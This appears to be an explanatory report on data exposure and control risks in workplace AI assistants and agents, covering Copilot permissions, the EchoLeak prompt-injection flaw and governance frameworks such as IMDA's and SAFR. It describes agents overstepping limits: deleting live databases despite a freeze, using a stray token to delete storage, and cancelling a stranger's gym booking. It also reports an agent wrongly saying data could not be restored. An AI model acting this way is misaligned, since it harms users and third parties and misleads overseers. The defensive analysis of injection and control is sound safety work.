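Suppose a warehouse supervisor at the wholesaler is planning next year's shifts and asks Copilot, "What would it cost to move two people from days to nights?" According to Microsoft's technical documentation, the request goes through roughly these steps:

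1. The supervisor types the question in Word, Teams or another program that includes Copilot.
2. Copilot takes on the supervisor's access rights. It can use a document only if the supervisor may open it, and an encrypted document only if the supervisor also has the right to extract its contents.
3. Within those limits, Copilot searches the firm's emails, chats and files for relevant passages. If the firm allows web search, it can add results from Bing.
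4. Copilot puts the question and the passages into one prompt and sends it to the model.
5. The model produces an answer. Microsoft's software then runs security, compliance and privacy checks and returns the answer, with citations the supervisor can open.
6. Microsoft can record the prompt, the answer and the content it referred to. Administrators can look these up in Purview, its product for data protection and compliance.

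The search in the third step matches meaning as well as exact words. Software turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A question about the cost of a night shift can therefore bring up a file on "remuneration" that contains none of the supervisor's words. Microsoft automatically builds an index of these vectors for every Copilot customer, and customers can't disable it.

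The permission check in the second step tests whether the supervisor is allowed to open a file, but not whether anyone meant to grant that access. The log has the same weakness, because an entry for a file shared by mistake looks like any other entry.

### A salary file that nobody had found

In 2021 the wholesaler's office manager saved a spreadsheet of everyone's pay as "Overview_v3" on the internal site for planning an office move. All 100 employees could open the site. Nobody visited it after the move, and the file stayed there for five years.

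When the supervisor asks about night shifts, Copilot now retrieves the spreadsheet. It answers with two colleagues' pay and a link to the file, which also lists the other 98 salaries. The retrieval complied with every permission, and the supervisor did nothing wrong.

Copilot did not create this access, and an employee who typed "salary" into the ordinary search box might have found the same file. But that employee would have had to look for it, whereas the supervisor only wanted to plan shifts. If 100 employees each ask five questions a day, and one question in 1,000 touches on pay, Copilot will search for pay information about once every two working days.

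Who can find the file also depends on how the office manager shared it. According to Microsoft, a link that works for everyone in the organisation makes the file searchable only for people who have used the link. A file on a site that all staff may open goes into the organisation-wide index, so a firm looking for its own salary files should start with those sites.

John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, discusses a comedy sketch in which Copilot reads a restructuring plan and tells an employee that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that he had seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to the wrong employees. He explained that companies had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, but that effort doesn't deter software. Bargury named no cases, and Zenity sells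 monitoring for AI agents. Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, which is more convincing because Microsoft sells Copilot and has a commercial interest in playing down its risks.

Correct permissions on every file would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose one of the wholesaler's two marketing employees may read a budget showing that the two cost €95,000 together. That employee earns €41,000 and asks Copilot what the other one earns. Copilot can work it out by subtraction. The employee could too, but an assistant makes it much easier to combine facts from files that seemed harmless separately.

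### How much access employees leave unused

*96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (Cyera, 2026) reports that 2.4 million workers used only 4 percent of their 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Cyera, which sells data security software, did the analysis with Oso, which sells software for managing permissions.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) defines a permission as the ability to perform an action, such as viewing or deleting, on a resource. If an employee has permission to read documents and reads one, the report counts that permission as fully used, whether the employee could open one document or 1,000. The 96 percent is therefore not the share of files that employees never open. The report also found that workers touched 9 percent of the records they could reach, which is a more useful measure when an assistant reads files.

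Much of the unused access belongs to people who never open the application. In most applications, only four workers in 100 took any action during the 90 days, and those who did used 17 percent of their permissions. Multiplying these figures gives less than 1 percent, which is below the overall 4 percent. Either the active workers hold far more permissions than their colleagues, or the overall figure was averaged differently.

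Unused access can still be necessary. An accountant may need last year's records only once a year, and a deputy may need a colleague's files only when the colleague is ill. Both permissions will appear unused in a 90-day study. The sample is also unusual because it consists of companies that already buy tools to manage access and data risk. They may manage access more carefully than other firms, or they may have bought the tools because they had a problem.

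The general finding is still plausible, because Microsoft (2021) reported a similar pattern. Drawing on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations, it found that over 90 percent of identities used less than 5 percent of their cloud permissions. This earlier work also casts doubt on Cyera and Oso's claim to be the first to measure how companies use permissions in practice. Neither study shows how often an assistant has revealed something it should not have.

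### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

Firms can try to keep an assistant away from material that its user is allowed to read. In Microsoft's products, an employee can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on an email or document, and an administrator can write a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. As Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) explains, firms had mostly used such policies to stop confidential files from leaving the company, so blocking the use of those files inside the company was new.

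This protection failed in early 2026, when a code error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and by 10 February it was rolling out a repair. The fault lasted at least about three weeks. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* notes that it was unclear when the fault had started, and Fox News reported that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations it affected.

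ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's defence that nobody had seen anything they were not already authorised to see. This is probably true, since people are allowed to read their own drafts and sent emails. But the policy is meant to keep labelled text away from the assistant even when the user is allowed to read it. If the wholesaler had promised a customer that no AI would process their contract negotiations, Copilot could have processed them anyway without anyone at the wholesaler noticing.

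Customers could verify only part of what had happened. The Office365ITPros article describes a test using an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled confidential. When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The repair had already reached the tester's organisation, so the test showed that the protection now worked, but not what Copilot had done in January.

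To investigate the January error, a firm could search its audit records for answers that drew on labelled emails. However, those records come from the vendor that made the error, and GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* notes that Copilot had been criticized a few months earlier for a fault that allowed false audit logs. Customers also could not tell whether the error had always existed or came with an update. Office365ITPros asked Microsoft to publish a report on this and observed that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test because confidential emails end up there.

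The wholesaler caused the problem with its salary file and can fix it in a minute by moving the file. The customers affected by the email fault had set their labels and policies correctly, so until Microsoft repaired the code, they could only wait, restrict Copilot or tell employees not to use it for email.

### Outside text and private data in one prompt

Someone outside the firm can also exploit an assistant's access through prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The risk arises because the question and the retrieved passages go into the same prompt, in the fourth step of the supervisor's request. An application can mark which words came from the user and which from an email, but the model calculates its answer from all of them and may still follow instructions in the email.

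Ordinary software can often prevent similar attacks by accepting input only in a strict format, such as a date or a customer number. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that this doesn't work reliably for natural language. A supplier's email that says "please send the delivery documents by Friday" also contains an instruction, and the assistant is supposed to report it to the employee.

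EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security found and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee a specially written email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, the prompt contained both the outsider's text and the firm's private data. The text could then cause Copilot to send some of that data outside the firm, without the employee clicking on anything.

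Microsoft repaired the fault on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published it in June. Customers did not need to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the fault to steal data. EchoLeak showed that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but it did not show how common such attacks are.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the same team, now at Cato Networks, published three more faults of this kind on 3 December 2026. Microsoft had patched all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato sells security products and has reason to stress the danger, but four such faults in two years suggest that repairs have closed particular attack routes without reliably separating outside text from instructions.

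These attacks also make excessive access more harmful. With inherited permissions, an attacker who misleads the supervisor's assistant can reach at most what the supervisor can open, but that includes everyone's pay while the salary file is on an open site.

### What each remedy costs in usefulness

According to TechTarget, many of the most valuable uses of AI need the data that companies most want to protect. The remedies for this conflict differ in how much of that value companies give up.

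| Remedy | What it helps against | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unneeded permissions | Files shared too widely; it also limits what an attacker can reach | Vendor faults; facts combined from permitted files | Small, unless someone loses access they occasionally need |
| Labels with a blocking policy | Sensitive files, even where the user may read them | Files with no label or the wrong one; faults in the policy | The assistant can't help authorised staff with those files |
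| Excluding a site from search | Everything stored on that site | Copies elsewhere; people who open the site directly | Ordinary search no longer finds the files either |
| Excluding outside emails | Instructions hidden in those emails | Outside text that arrives in other ways | Answers omit what customers and suppliers wrote |
| Filtering answers | Some sensitive details and suspicious links | Anything the filter doesn't recognise | Some legitimate answers arrive incomplete |
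| Testing with planted files | Undetected mistakes and faults | It finds problems but prevents none | None, apart from staff time |

Removing unneeded permissions is the best place to start because it corrects the mistake itself, protecting the salary file from curious employees as well as from Copilot. But it can take a lot of work. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) claims that in a typical company, every employee can open more than 23,000 sensitive files. At one minute per file, checking them all would take almost 400 hours. It is quicker to list the sites that all staff can open, ask who still needs each one, and remove everyone else's access.

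Labels allow finer distinctions, but only when someone has applied them correctly. Cyera says that 97 percent of the sensitive data it finds has no label, that 83 percent of existing labels are wrong or too weak, and that about 40 percent of file types can't be labeled. It gives these figures on a page advertising a free scan and doesn't explain how it decides which data is sensitive, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Cyera names CSV as one of the file types that can't be labeled, which would matter to any firm that exports its payroll in that format.

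Microsoft plans to address part of this gap. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) describes a control that would keep files and emails already classified as sensitive by software out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant, even if they have no label. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. The control will depend on accurate classification, and harmless files that the software mistakes for sensitive ones will also be left out of answers.

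Excluding a whole site is simpler, but it also removes the site from ordinary search, because Microsoft doesn't let customers remove a site only from the index that Copilot uses. Microsoft recommends exclusion only for sensitive data such as payroll, personnel or financial records. The wholesaler would lose little by excluding its payroll site, since the two people who use it know where everything is. Losing search for the contract folder would be serious, because a clerk disputing an invoice might then miss the amendment that explains the price.

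If an assistant gives no notice that a policy has withheld content, the user may take an incomplete answer for a complete one. Microsoft has therefore introduced a standard notice that a policy has restricted some content. A general notice like this is safer than one that confirms restricted content exists on a particular subject. In the Project Bunny test, Copilot confirmed that a confidential email about the project existed. If the project had been a round of redundancies, an employee who had heard only a rumour would have learned a lot from that reply.

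Filters on the assistant's answers are better as an additional safeguard than as the main one. Copilot already had such filters in 2025, and they did not stop EchoLeak. A strict filter also removes useful material. If it withholds every bank account number, for example, the accounts department can't use the assistant to check a supplier's payment details.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text separate from internal documents, and accept that the assistant may then ignore relevant information. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that does this for email. When it is on, Copilot ignores emails from senders outside the firm's own domains. The setting is in preview, off by default and due for general release in February 2027. It checks only the sender's domain, so it would probably miss an outside email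 forwarded by a colleague, and it doesn't cover a supplier's document saved to a shared site.

The setting would remove most of the assistant's usefulness for the wholesaler's customer service staff, since nearly all their work begins with an email from outside the company. But administrators can choose which employees the setting covers. The wholesaler could apply it only to the managing director and the two payroll employees, who can open the most sensitive files.

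Planted files show whether the other measures work. The wholesaler could create a false salary list with invented names, store it on the payroll site, and ask Copilot about those names from an ordinary employee's account. It should wait at least a day, because Microsoft indexes new files on shared sites daily, and then ask the same questions from a payroll employee's account. If Copilot doesn't find the list there either, the first result proves nothing. (If the firm has excluded the site from search, it can open the list directly to check that it is there.)

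The test needs several attempts because search results and answers vary. If a faulty setting exposes the list in 30 percent of attempts, five attempts will all miss it about 17 percent of the time, and ten attempts about 3 percent. For labelled emails, the wholesaler should plant one in every mail folder, including Sent Items and Drafts. A customer running that test every week in January 2026 would probably have found Microsoft's error before the advisory arrived.

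## Identities, permissions and limits for AI agents

An AI office assistant with too much access can reveal a colleague's salary to an employee. An agent with the same access might also change the salary, because agents can write to the firm's systems as well as read them. Firms that use agents therefore have to decide in whose name each one acts, what it may change, and what stops it when it goes wrong.

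### The agent's loop

An agent makes a tool call, reads the result and chooses the next call. Its prompt contains the goal and everything that has happened so far. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the surrounding software stops it.

In the dispute over the 500 cartons, the wholesaler's agent issued a wrong credit because its search missed the contract amendment. If the search had returned the amendment, the agent would have taken a different next step. Because nobody had written down the sequence of steps beforehand, it could not be tested in full.

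*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes the loop as perception, reasoning, action and iterative learning. "Learning" can be misleading, because the model usually stays the same during a task. The prompt grows with each result, and some agents also save notes in a memory for later tasks. A wrong note, such as "this supplier overcharges", can affect how the agent handles an invoice that arrives a month later.

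Error messages go into the prompt like any other tool result. If a tool returns "access denied", the model may request help from a person or try another way to reach the goal. Such persistence is useful when a server is busy, but dangerous when a rule is blocking the model.

Agents also make mistakes when they call tools. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agent can call a tool that doesn't exist, the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input. A call to a tool that doesn't exist fails, but accounting software will probably accept a credit to supplier 4471 instead of 4417 because the request is valid.

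A wrong credit changes the supplier's balance at once, whereas an error in generated text has no effect until somebody acts on it. Other programs then use the wrong balance, so the next payment run transfers too little, and the supplier's software may put the wholesaler's next order on hold. By the time the clerk notices, the balance and the payment both need correcting, and the supplier may have to release the order. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads to orders far too large or too small in later steps.

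### Small error rates in long tasks

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to settle a dispute, and each step has an independent 99 percent chance of being right. All 20 steps will be right in about 82 percent of runs (0.99 to the 20th power), so about 18 percent will contain at least one mistake. With 100 steps, the share of runs with a mistake rises to 63 percent. To keep that share at 1 percent for a 20-step task, each step would have to be right about 99.95 percent of the time.

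In practice, an agent's steps are rarely independent. At 300 disputes a month, the agent takes 6,000 steps and makes 60 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, they affect about 55 disputes. If they come in clusters of four, because one misunderstanding leads to the next, they affect only 15, but each of those disputes is harder to repair. The 18 percent is the share of disputes with at least one mistake, not the share that fail, since the agent may correct a mistake or the mistake may not matter.

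The cost of a mistake depends on the step. Suppose the wholesaler also lets the agent pay the supplier once a dispute is settled. The table uses invented costs and assumes that each mistake affects only its own step.

| Type of step | Steps per dispute | Mistakes a month | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up records | 12 | 36 | €1 | €36 |
| Calculating and drafting | 4 | 12 | €5 | €60 |
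| Changing the ledger | 2 | 6 | €10 | €60 |
| Emailing the supplier | 1 | 3 | €150 | €450 |
| Paying | 1 | 3 | €4,000 | €12,000 |
| All | 20 | 60 | | €12,606 |

Payments account for 5 percent of the mistakes and 95 percent of the cost, because the firm can reverse a ledger entry itself but needs the recipient's help to recover money. Halving the model's error rate at every step would save €6,303 a month. A rule in the banking software that allows payments only to bank accounts already on file would save €8,000 with the same model, if it stopped two of the three wrong payments.

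The assumption that mistakes stay in their own step understates the risk of look-ups. A failed search that the agent repeats does almost no harm, but the search that missed the amendment led to a wrong credit and a wrong email. Limits on the last steps also reduce this damage, as long as they don't rely on what the agent found earlier.

### Whose name the agent acts under

An agent needs a credential, such as a password, a key or a token, to use the firm's systems. A token is a string of characters that software presents to show what it is allowed to do. The firm can restrict a token to certain operations and set it to expire after, say, an hour.

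A firm can give an AI agent an employee's login, a service account shared by several programs, or an identity of its own.

| | Employee's login | Shared service account | The agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the log show? | The employee's name, as if they had done the work | The account's name, which may stand for several programs | The agent's name and, if the firm records it, the person it acted for |
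| Whose rights apply? | The employee's, including rights the task doesn't need | The combined rights of every program that uses the account | Those the firm granted to this agent |
| How does the firm withdraw access? | It ends the employee's sessions and changes the password, which interrupts the employee too | It changes the key, and every program that uses the account stops until someone updates it | It disables one identity, and everything else continues |

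The shared account is often the easiest to set up because it already exists. Suppose an agent uses the same account as a wholesaler's nightly invoice import, and 40 supplier records disappear at 2 a.m. The log shows which account deleted them, but not which program. Disabling the account would stop the agent, but no invoices would arrive the next morning, so a manager might well hesitate and leave the agent running.

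Giving an agent its own identity solves these problems but can let users exceed their own rights. Suppose the agent may read every contract, while a clerk may read only those of suppliers A to M. If the agent answers anyone who asks, the clerk can use it to read the other contracts. IMDA recommends that people not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. The software then has to allow only what both the user and the agent may do. If the clerk may issue credits of up to €1,000 and the agent up to €500, the agent may issue credits of up to €500 for this clerk and read only the contracts of suppliers A to M.

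IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should distinguish what the agent did independently from what it did for a particular user. Its permissions should be limited to a period or session, and it should not be able to pass them on. But IMDA acknowledges that current systems handle this badly. Most grant fixed permissions to one individual, whereas an agent may serve several people with different permissions or start other agents to do part of the work.

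*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper from a NIST cybersecurity centre that builds example systems from commercial products. It proposes a project on identities for agents inside companies. The project would link each agent to the users it acts for, record its actions under its own identity and track where its input came from. The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

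The centre would start from existing standards. One is OAuth, which lets one program use another with a restricted token instead of the user's password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, already uses it. Another standard, SCIM, could create and remove an agent's accounts in many applications at once. When the wholesaler retires an agent, it would then not have to remember to close the agent's account at the parcel company.

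Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. A firm that gives each agent its own identity still has to decide which rights each agent should have.

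Under the strictest form of least privilege, the wholesaler's agent could not have found the amendment, because it was in the purchasing department's folder. Permission to read that folder would have prevented the error, while permission to issue larger credits could only have made it worse. A firm can therefore grant read access more freely than write access, unless the extra material is sensitive or the agent also reads outside text that might contain a prompt injection.

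### Two deleted databases and a gym class

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which also provides the servers the application runs on. He had declared a freeze on changes, but according to his public posts at the time, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it with Replit's rollback function.

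The agent had access to the live database while it was developing the program, and the freeze was only an instruction in its prompt. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a public post that a coding agent in the program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude, had trouble with a credential while working in a test environment. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but Railway's system also accepted it for deletions.

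The backups were in the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both. The latest separate copy was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data, and its chief executive said the company had changed the system to delay such deletions. PocketOS had a test environment, but it did not protect the live system because the agent could access a credential for that system.

Both accounts come mainly from customers with reason to be angry, though the companies did not dispute the deletions. Many press reports quoted the agents' own explanations and apologies, but these are poor evidence of what went wrong. IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model writes while it works may not faithfully explain its actions, and an apology written afterwards deserves no more trust.

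A smaller case shows that an agent can harm someone other than its user. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his personal agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and could not undo the cancellation. The gym presumably never meant to let members cancel each other's bookings, but its server did not prevent it.

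Isolated cases like these don't show how often agents exceed their authority. The same commentary reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs with agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These were stress tests, and one run may have contained several of the actions, so the 16 percent ratio of actions to runs is not an estimate of how many of a firm's own tasks would involve an unauthorised action.

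### Limits outside the model

A limit in the receiving system can make an action impossible, whatever the model requests, whereas an instruction in the prompt only makes it less likely. IMDA therefore advises firms to prefer fixed rules in the software around the model, especially for risky actions, and to keep model-based safeguards for dangers that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content. Five kinds of fixed limit are particularly useful.

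**Narrow credentials** allow only what the task needs. PocketOS's token would have been harmless if Railway's system had restricted it to managing web addresses. When a vendor offers only tokens with full access, the firm should keep them where the agent can't read them, or choose a different vendor for that job.

**Spending caps** need to cover totals as well as single transactions. The wholesaler's agent is allowed to issue credits of up to €500. If a fault makes it issue the same €400 credit 50 times, each credit is within the limit, but they total €20,000. A daily cap of €4,000 would stop it after ten credits. A rule allowing one credit per invoice would stop it after the first, but would not catch 50 wrong credits on 50 different invoices.

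**Separate test systems** let a firm watch an agent make mistakes on copied or invented data. These systems need their own credentials, and no file in them should contain a key to the live system.

Reversible operations give people time to notice an agent's mistakes. Software can hide a deleted record for 30 days before removing it, or hold a payment until the next morning. These delays take up some storage and slow some work, and a firm may have to shorten them where the law requires it to erase personal data. Backups should be kept in an account that the agent's credentials can't open.

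**Lists of permitted actions** block any action not on them. According to SC Media, Anthropic's framework for trustworthy agents marks each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. Such lists work well when an agent has a few specific tools, but badly when it operates a computer through the screen, because permission to click can let it send a payment as well as save a draft.

Rights that look harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns that an agent able to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments undoes the traditional separation of duties. A firm that would not give one clerk all three rights should not give them to one agent. Dividing them among three agents helps only if the agents have separate credentials and don't all accept the same false document.

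Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, combines several of these limits for its own payroll agent. Each month, the head of human resources issues the agent a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records it may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected part of the processor, where software performs the calculations. The agent receives only reference numbers and categories. The protected area also checks every action and blocks anything outside the authorisation.

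The company says that this eliminates the risk of the agent leaking the data. That is plausible for data the agent never receives, but Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and IMDA, which reproduces the case, reports no independent test. The ceiling on the total also can't show whether the money goes to the right people, because two employees could receive each other's salaries without changing the total.

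A firm should test an agent's limits by trying to break them, as IMDA recommends for access restrictions. The wholesaler could use the agent's credential to send a request for a €501 credit to the accounting software, bypassing the model. If it asked the agent instead and the agent refused, the software's limit would remain untested, and the model might answer differently another day.

### Singapore's framework for agents

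Singapore published the first version of IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026 and called it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Raji and Bashir likewise found no other formal framework devoted to agents at the time. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is a best-practice guide, so firms can choose which parts to follow.

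It advises firms to assess and limit risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and tell users what the agent can do and what their own responsibilities are. The risk assessment separates the severity of a possible failure from its likelihood. A failure would be more severe if the agent handles sensitive data, has write access or can take actions that are hard to reverse. It is more likely if the agent is free to choose its own steps, performs complex tasks or interacts with other agents. Access to outside systems increases both severity and likelihood.

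This separation helps a firm choose a remedy. Giving the wholesaler's agent a fixed procedure makes errors less likely, while a lower credit limit makes them less expensive. IMDA adds that some tasks don't need an agent. If every price dispute followed the same six steps, an ordinary program could carry them out and the firm would have less to supervise.

Dayos, a software company in Singapore, used a similar assessment when it gave its internal IT requests to an agent. It scored each type of request by the severity of an error, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 percent, such as changes to security settings.

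Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is questionable. If an impostor requests the reset, the firm can change the password again, but the impostor may already have read the mailbox. The agent asks the requester to confirm each solution, but an impostor would confirm it too. Biweekly checks of a sample might uncover the mistake much too late. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs, but the case includes no error rates.

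MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sets a different limit for agents built into the software it buys. By default, they may act only within their vendor's own products, because the vendor will have tested them there but may not have tested them with other systems. Under this rule, an agent in the wholesaler's accounting software could correct an entry but not send an email through Microsoft's system. This would be less convenient, but the wholesaler could explain the rule to every employee.

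The companies in the framework's cases differ in how much they restrict their agents. Stability Solutions, an American and Singaporean company, runs 26 agents around the clock and gives its internal system as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams. This is hard to reconcile with least privilege, and the company applies stricter limits only to an agent that talks to outsiders. Broad access and least privilege may both work, but the companies describe their own successes, and none reports how often its limits stopped an agent or failed to.

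Academic research does not yet fill this gap. Raji and Bashir selected 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents from more than 3,000 search results and labeled only one of them empirical.

### SAFR: a checkpoint before each action

*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) turns similar ideas into a design for banks, insurers and payment companies. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published it with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution.

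Fintech News Singapore describes four components for controlling AI agents. The first establishes the agent's identity, and the second stores the institution's rules. The third, a "disposition engine", compares each proposed action with the agent's authority, the institution's rules and the risk thresholds. It can approve the action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring. The fourth, an audit log, records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome in a form that reveals later tampering.

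If the wholesaler used such a checkpoint, its agent would propose a €400 credit to the carton supplier, and the engine would approve it after confirming that the agent may issue credits, the amount is below €500 and the supplier exists. The checkpoint would stop a credit of €4,000 but not the mistaken €400 one, because no rule checks for missing contract amendments. A rule that flags any credit for a supplier whose prices rose on other recent invoices might catch the mistake, but somebody would have to think of that rule beforehand.

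An institution can install SAFR in two ways. The agent can produce a record for the checkpoint before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's outgoing requests to other systems. The gateway suits existing agents that the institution can't easily rebuild. However, an agent that finds a spare token, as PocketOS's did, could bypass the gateway unless the network blocks every direct connection.

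MAS reports uses of AI agents in payments, wealth management and client engagement. The companies involved include Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, OCBC and Manulife. In some of these uses, the agent only prepares material for people. For instance, OCBC's private bank has agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, and IMDA notes that the agents make no decisions about clients or risk. This example shows that banks can divide work into narrow tasks, but it provides little evidence of how well a checkpoint handles thousands of payments.

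SAFR also creates no obligations. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what future rules might require. A bank can't assume that following SAFR will satisfy its supervisor.

SAFR lets each institution set the rules at its checkpoint. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) likewise argues that the deploying firm should have the final say over consequential actions. In Wang's view, model developers know most about what their models can do and should restrict dangerous capabilities, but they usually don't know a firm's contracts, approval rules or customers, and they don't bear most of the consequences of a particular payment. Wang also wants a record of each action that doesn't depend on any one vendor's software.

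Wang writes from a company and promotes a system he proposed himself, so he has a stake in the comparison. The argument about knowledge is still convincing, because no developer could know that the wholesaler accepts errors of up to €500. But a firm's final say is of little use if the firm can't enforce it. When a vendor hosts the agent and gives the customer only an on-off switch, the customer can decide that a €600 credit needs a second look but can't configure the agent to follow that rule.

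### Unapproved agents and registers

Rules also have no effect on agents the firm doesn't know about. An unapproved agent may hold a credential and keep working while its owner is on holiday or after they have left the company, whereas an unapproved chat tool receives whatever an employee pastes into it.

OpenClaw, the program in the gym case, is a free personal assistant that people control through chat applications such as Telegram. An employee can install it on a work laptop and connect it to email and files, hoping to save an hour a day. IMDA warns that its default settings are permissive and advises against installing it on a main work device that holds sensitive data, or giving one agent access to everything. A firm that allows experiments could provide a spare laptop, a separate mailbox and copies of files, which would give the employee most of the benefit.

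Departments can also accumulate agents without anyone breaking a rule. IMDA calls this agent sprawl and recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system. The firm can then see which agents exist, notice unusual ones and remove those it no longer needs. It can also more easily find agents that work against each other, such as one that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another that blocks them to protect revenue.

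An entry in such a register needs more than a product name. For the wholesaler's dispute agent, it would list the head of accounts as owner, the systems the agent can read and change, the €500 limit and the daily cap. It would also record where each credential is stored, when it expires and how to disable it. The expiry date matters most when people forget the agent, because if the owner has to renew its access every 90 days, an abandoned agent loses its access automatically.

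A register that relies on employees to report their agents will be incomplete, so the firm should compare it with the credentials its systems have issued. Suppose the wholesaler's register contains nine agents, but an administrator finds 14 keys, tokens and service accounts that appear to belong to agents. Of the five unregistered credentials, two might be left over from trials, two might belong to a vendor's new feature, and one might connect a salesperson's personal AI assistant to the customer database.

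The administrator can disable the two old trials immediately, but should talk to the salesperson before disabling the assistant's token. The assistant may have saved customer data elsewhere, and disabling the token won't delete those copies. This comparison also misses any agent that uses an employee's own password, since its activity looks like the employee's. The firm may notice 300 record changes in ten minutes, or activity at 3 a.m., but an agent that works slowly during office hours could go unnoticed for a long time.

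## Approving, recording and stopping what agents do

Even if a firm registers all its agents and limits their credentials, an agent can still do something that its permissions allow but that is wrong in a particular case. Help Net Security reports that nearly half of the respondents to OneTrust's survey had at least one incident in the past year in which AI systems or agents took unapproved actions. The figure counts a misplaced calendar entry the same as a deleted database, and firms with good records will report more incidents than firms that don't check for them. It shows that such incidents are common among firms, but not how often an agent's actions go wrong. In the same survey, 47 percent said their organisation encouraged the use of agents with controls in place, and another 40 percent said it did so while the controls were still developing.

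The usual remedy is an approval gate, which keeps a person in the loop. The claim that this keeps an agent under control has four premises:

1. The person sees the relevant facts.
2. The person understands them.
3. The person has time to consider them.
4. The person can refuse the action or undo it.

### What the approver sees and understands

Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler has to decide whether to approve the agent's €400 credit in the carton dispute. The screen shows only what the agent found, which doesn't include the contract amendment, so the clerk approves the credit.

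The approval step can include some facts from other systems. If the accounting software added the supplier's last ten invoices, the clerk might notice that the supplier had charged the higher price since March. But somebody has to decide beforehand which facts to add, and each one makes the review longer.

An agent's explanation can also mislead the person or program that checks it. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a second model rather than the user approves or blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. When Anthropic included them, the checker became worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. An explanation may persuade a person in the same way, so an approval gate could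 show the instruction and the proposed action first, and the agent's reasons only on request.

Complete information doesn't help an approver who can't interpret it. A clerk who can judge a credit request may not know what happens if the agent merges two supplier records. The firm can send such requests to someone who knows, and describe the effect ("moves 212 invoices, cannot be undone") instead of showing the command.

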